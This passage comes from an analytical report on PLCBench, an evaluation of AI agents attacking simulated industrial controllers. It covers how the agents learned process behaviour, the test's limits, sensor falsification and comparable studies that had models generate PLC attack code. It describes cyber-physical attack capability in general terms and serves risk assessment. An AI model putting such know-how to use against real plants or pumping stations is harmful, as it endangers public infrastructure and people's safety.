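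The agents mainly worked out which stored values mattered and how the process responded to them. Green and colleagues had listed identifying those values among the most time-consuming parts of a targeted attack, and Krotofil and colleagues had considered learning how a plant behaves the hardest part. So the agents did, on a small scale, work that specialists consider difficult.

In PLCBench, the researchers decided what would be harmful when they set the agents' goal. Krotofil and colleagues treat designing the harm as a separate task that often requires a specialist. The people who destroyed the Israeli food company's compressors must have known, or guessed correctly, what a refrigeration system can't withstand. An agent told only to damage that system would have had to work this out. A current model might well manage it for common equipment, using public engineering texts, but PLCBench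 provides no evidence either way.

The processes were also small and quick. The largest had four tanks and two pumps, while a chemical plant may have hundreds of control loops that affect one another. The researchers' own script, which was written with the correct steps, needed one to six minutes to reach each goal. An agent with an hour could therefore try something, see the result and try again many times. If a furnace takes half a day to respond, the same number of experiments could take weeks, and each would give the staff another chance to notice.

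Process knowledge is therefore probably a weak barrier at a site with one simple process and a writable controller, such as a pumping station. Many exposed controllers seem to be at sites like that. At a large plant, process knowledge may still be a strong barrier, especially against an attacker who wants to break something specific. But relying on it for long would be unwise, because the strongest model in the test handled the most complicated of the four processes, while the weaker models mostly did not.

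### What the test left out

PLCBench starts with the agent already able to reach the controller, which is the stage where an agent does most of its work in Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network. Starting there skips much of an attack on a well-separated plant but very little of an attack on an exposed controller.

The agents had other help that an attacker might lack. Their instructions stated that the task was achievable, whereas a real attacker can't know whether a plant's protections make the goal impossible. The instructions also included advice not to give up early and an explanation of how to experiment methodically. In addition, the agents had a separate tool that always showed the true state of the process, while an outsider may have to infer it from the PLC's own data.

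However, the researchers imposed limits that a real attacker would ignore. They barred the agents from reprogramming or stopping the PLC, sending it rapid streams of requests, or leaving a program running that kept rewriting a value. The Iran-affiliated group in the 2026 campaign rewrote control programs, a more powerful method than any the agents were allowed to use. The test may therefore understate the danger from an attacker with similar access and skills.

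The simulation could also have made the agents' goal easier to reach. The computer delivered sensor readings to the PLC as ordinary stored values, and the agents could write to some of these. In many real plants, a reading arrives by wire and the PLC refreshes it in every scan cycle, so falsifying it for long may be harder. The evaluator always used the true simulated state, so an agent could not succeed just by faking a reading, but a fake reading could have misled the control program.

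Zhou and colleagues say they did not study equipment damage, effects across a whole plant or how operators would respond. Operators' responses might have changed the results considerably. In 40 of the 115 runs that disturbed the process, the agent never sustained the goal even though nobody intervened. An operator who noticed an alarm and switched to manual control might have stopped some of the other 75, though an unstaffed pumping station may have nobody to do this.

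### Attacks that AI devised and people ran

PLCBench measures what agents can do but not their uplift, because the researchers did not give the same task to a human programmer or to an attacker using other software. Zhou and colleagues mention two such programs, SABOT (2012), which generated attacks tailored to a process, and ICSFlux (2026), which tests real PLCs for unsafe physical states without an AI agent. Someone who could use tools like these might already be able to do part of what GPT 5.5 did. The agent's main advantage is probably that its user needs less skill.

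Earlier studies asked models to devise attacks but left the remaining steps to people. *AttackLLM* (Ahmed, 2025) used language models to propose attack patterns for a water-treatment testbed, because researchers who build intrusion detectors have too few examples. The models produced more patterns than the 36 scenarios written by human experts. This shows that models can suggest what to attack, which is the step PLCBench left out. But proposing an attack is much easier than making one work, and the models' patterns weren't necessarily better than the experts' just because there were more of them.

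Cook and colleagues came closer to a real attack in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2026), the study that produced the scripts with mismatched libraries. They varied how much they told the models about the target and, according to Rashid and colleagues, validated scripts against live controllers. So models had produced attack code that worked on real PLCs before PLCBench appeared. But Zhou and colleagues note that the study did not connect the PLCs to a running process, and they rate its evidence of physical effects as partial at best.

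An agent can in principle replace a mismatched library when the connection fails, but PLCBench suggests that recovering from a failed connection is hard. Of the 48 runs that never read any data from the Beckhoff controller, 40 used all 100 actions trying.
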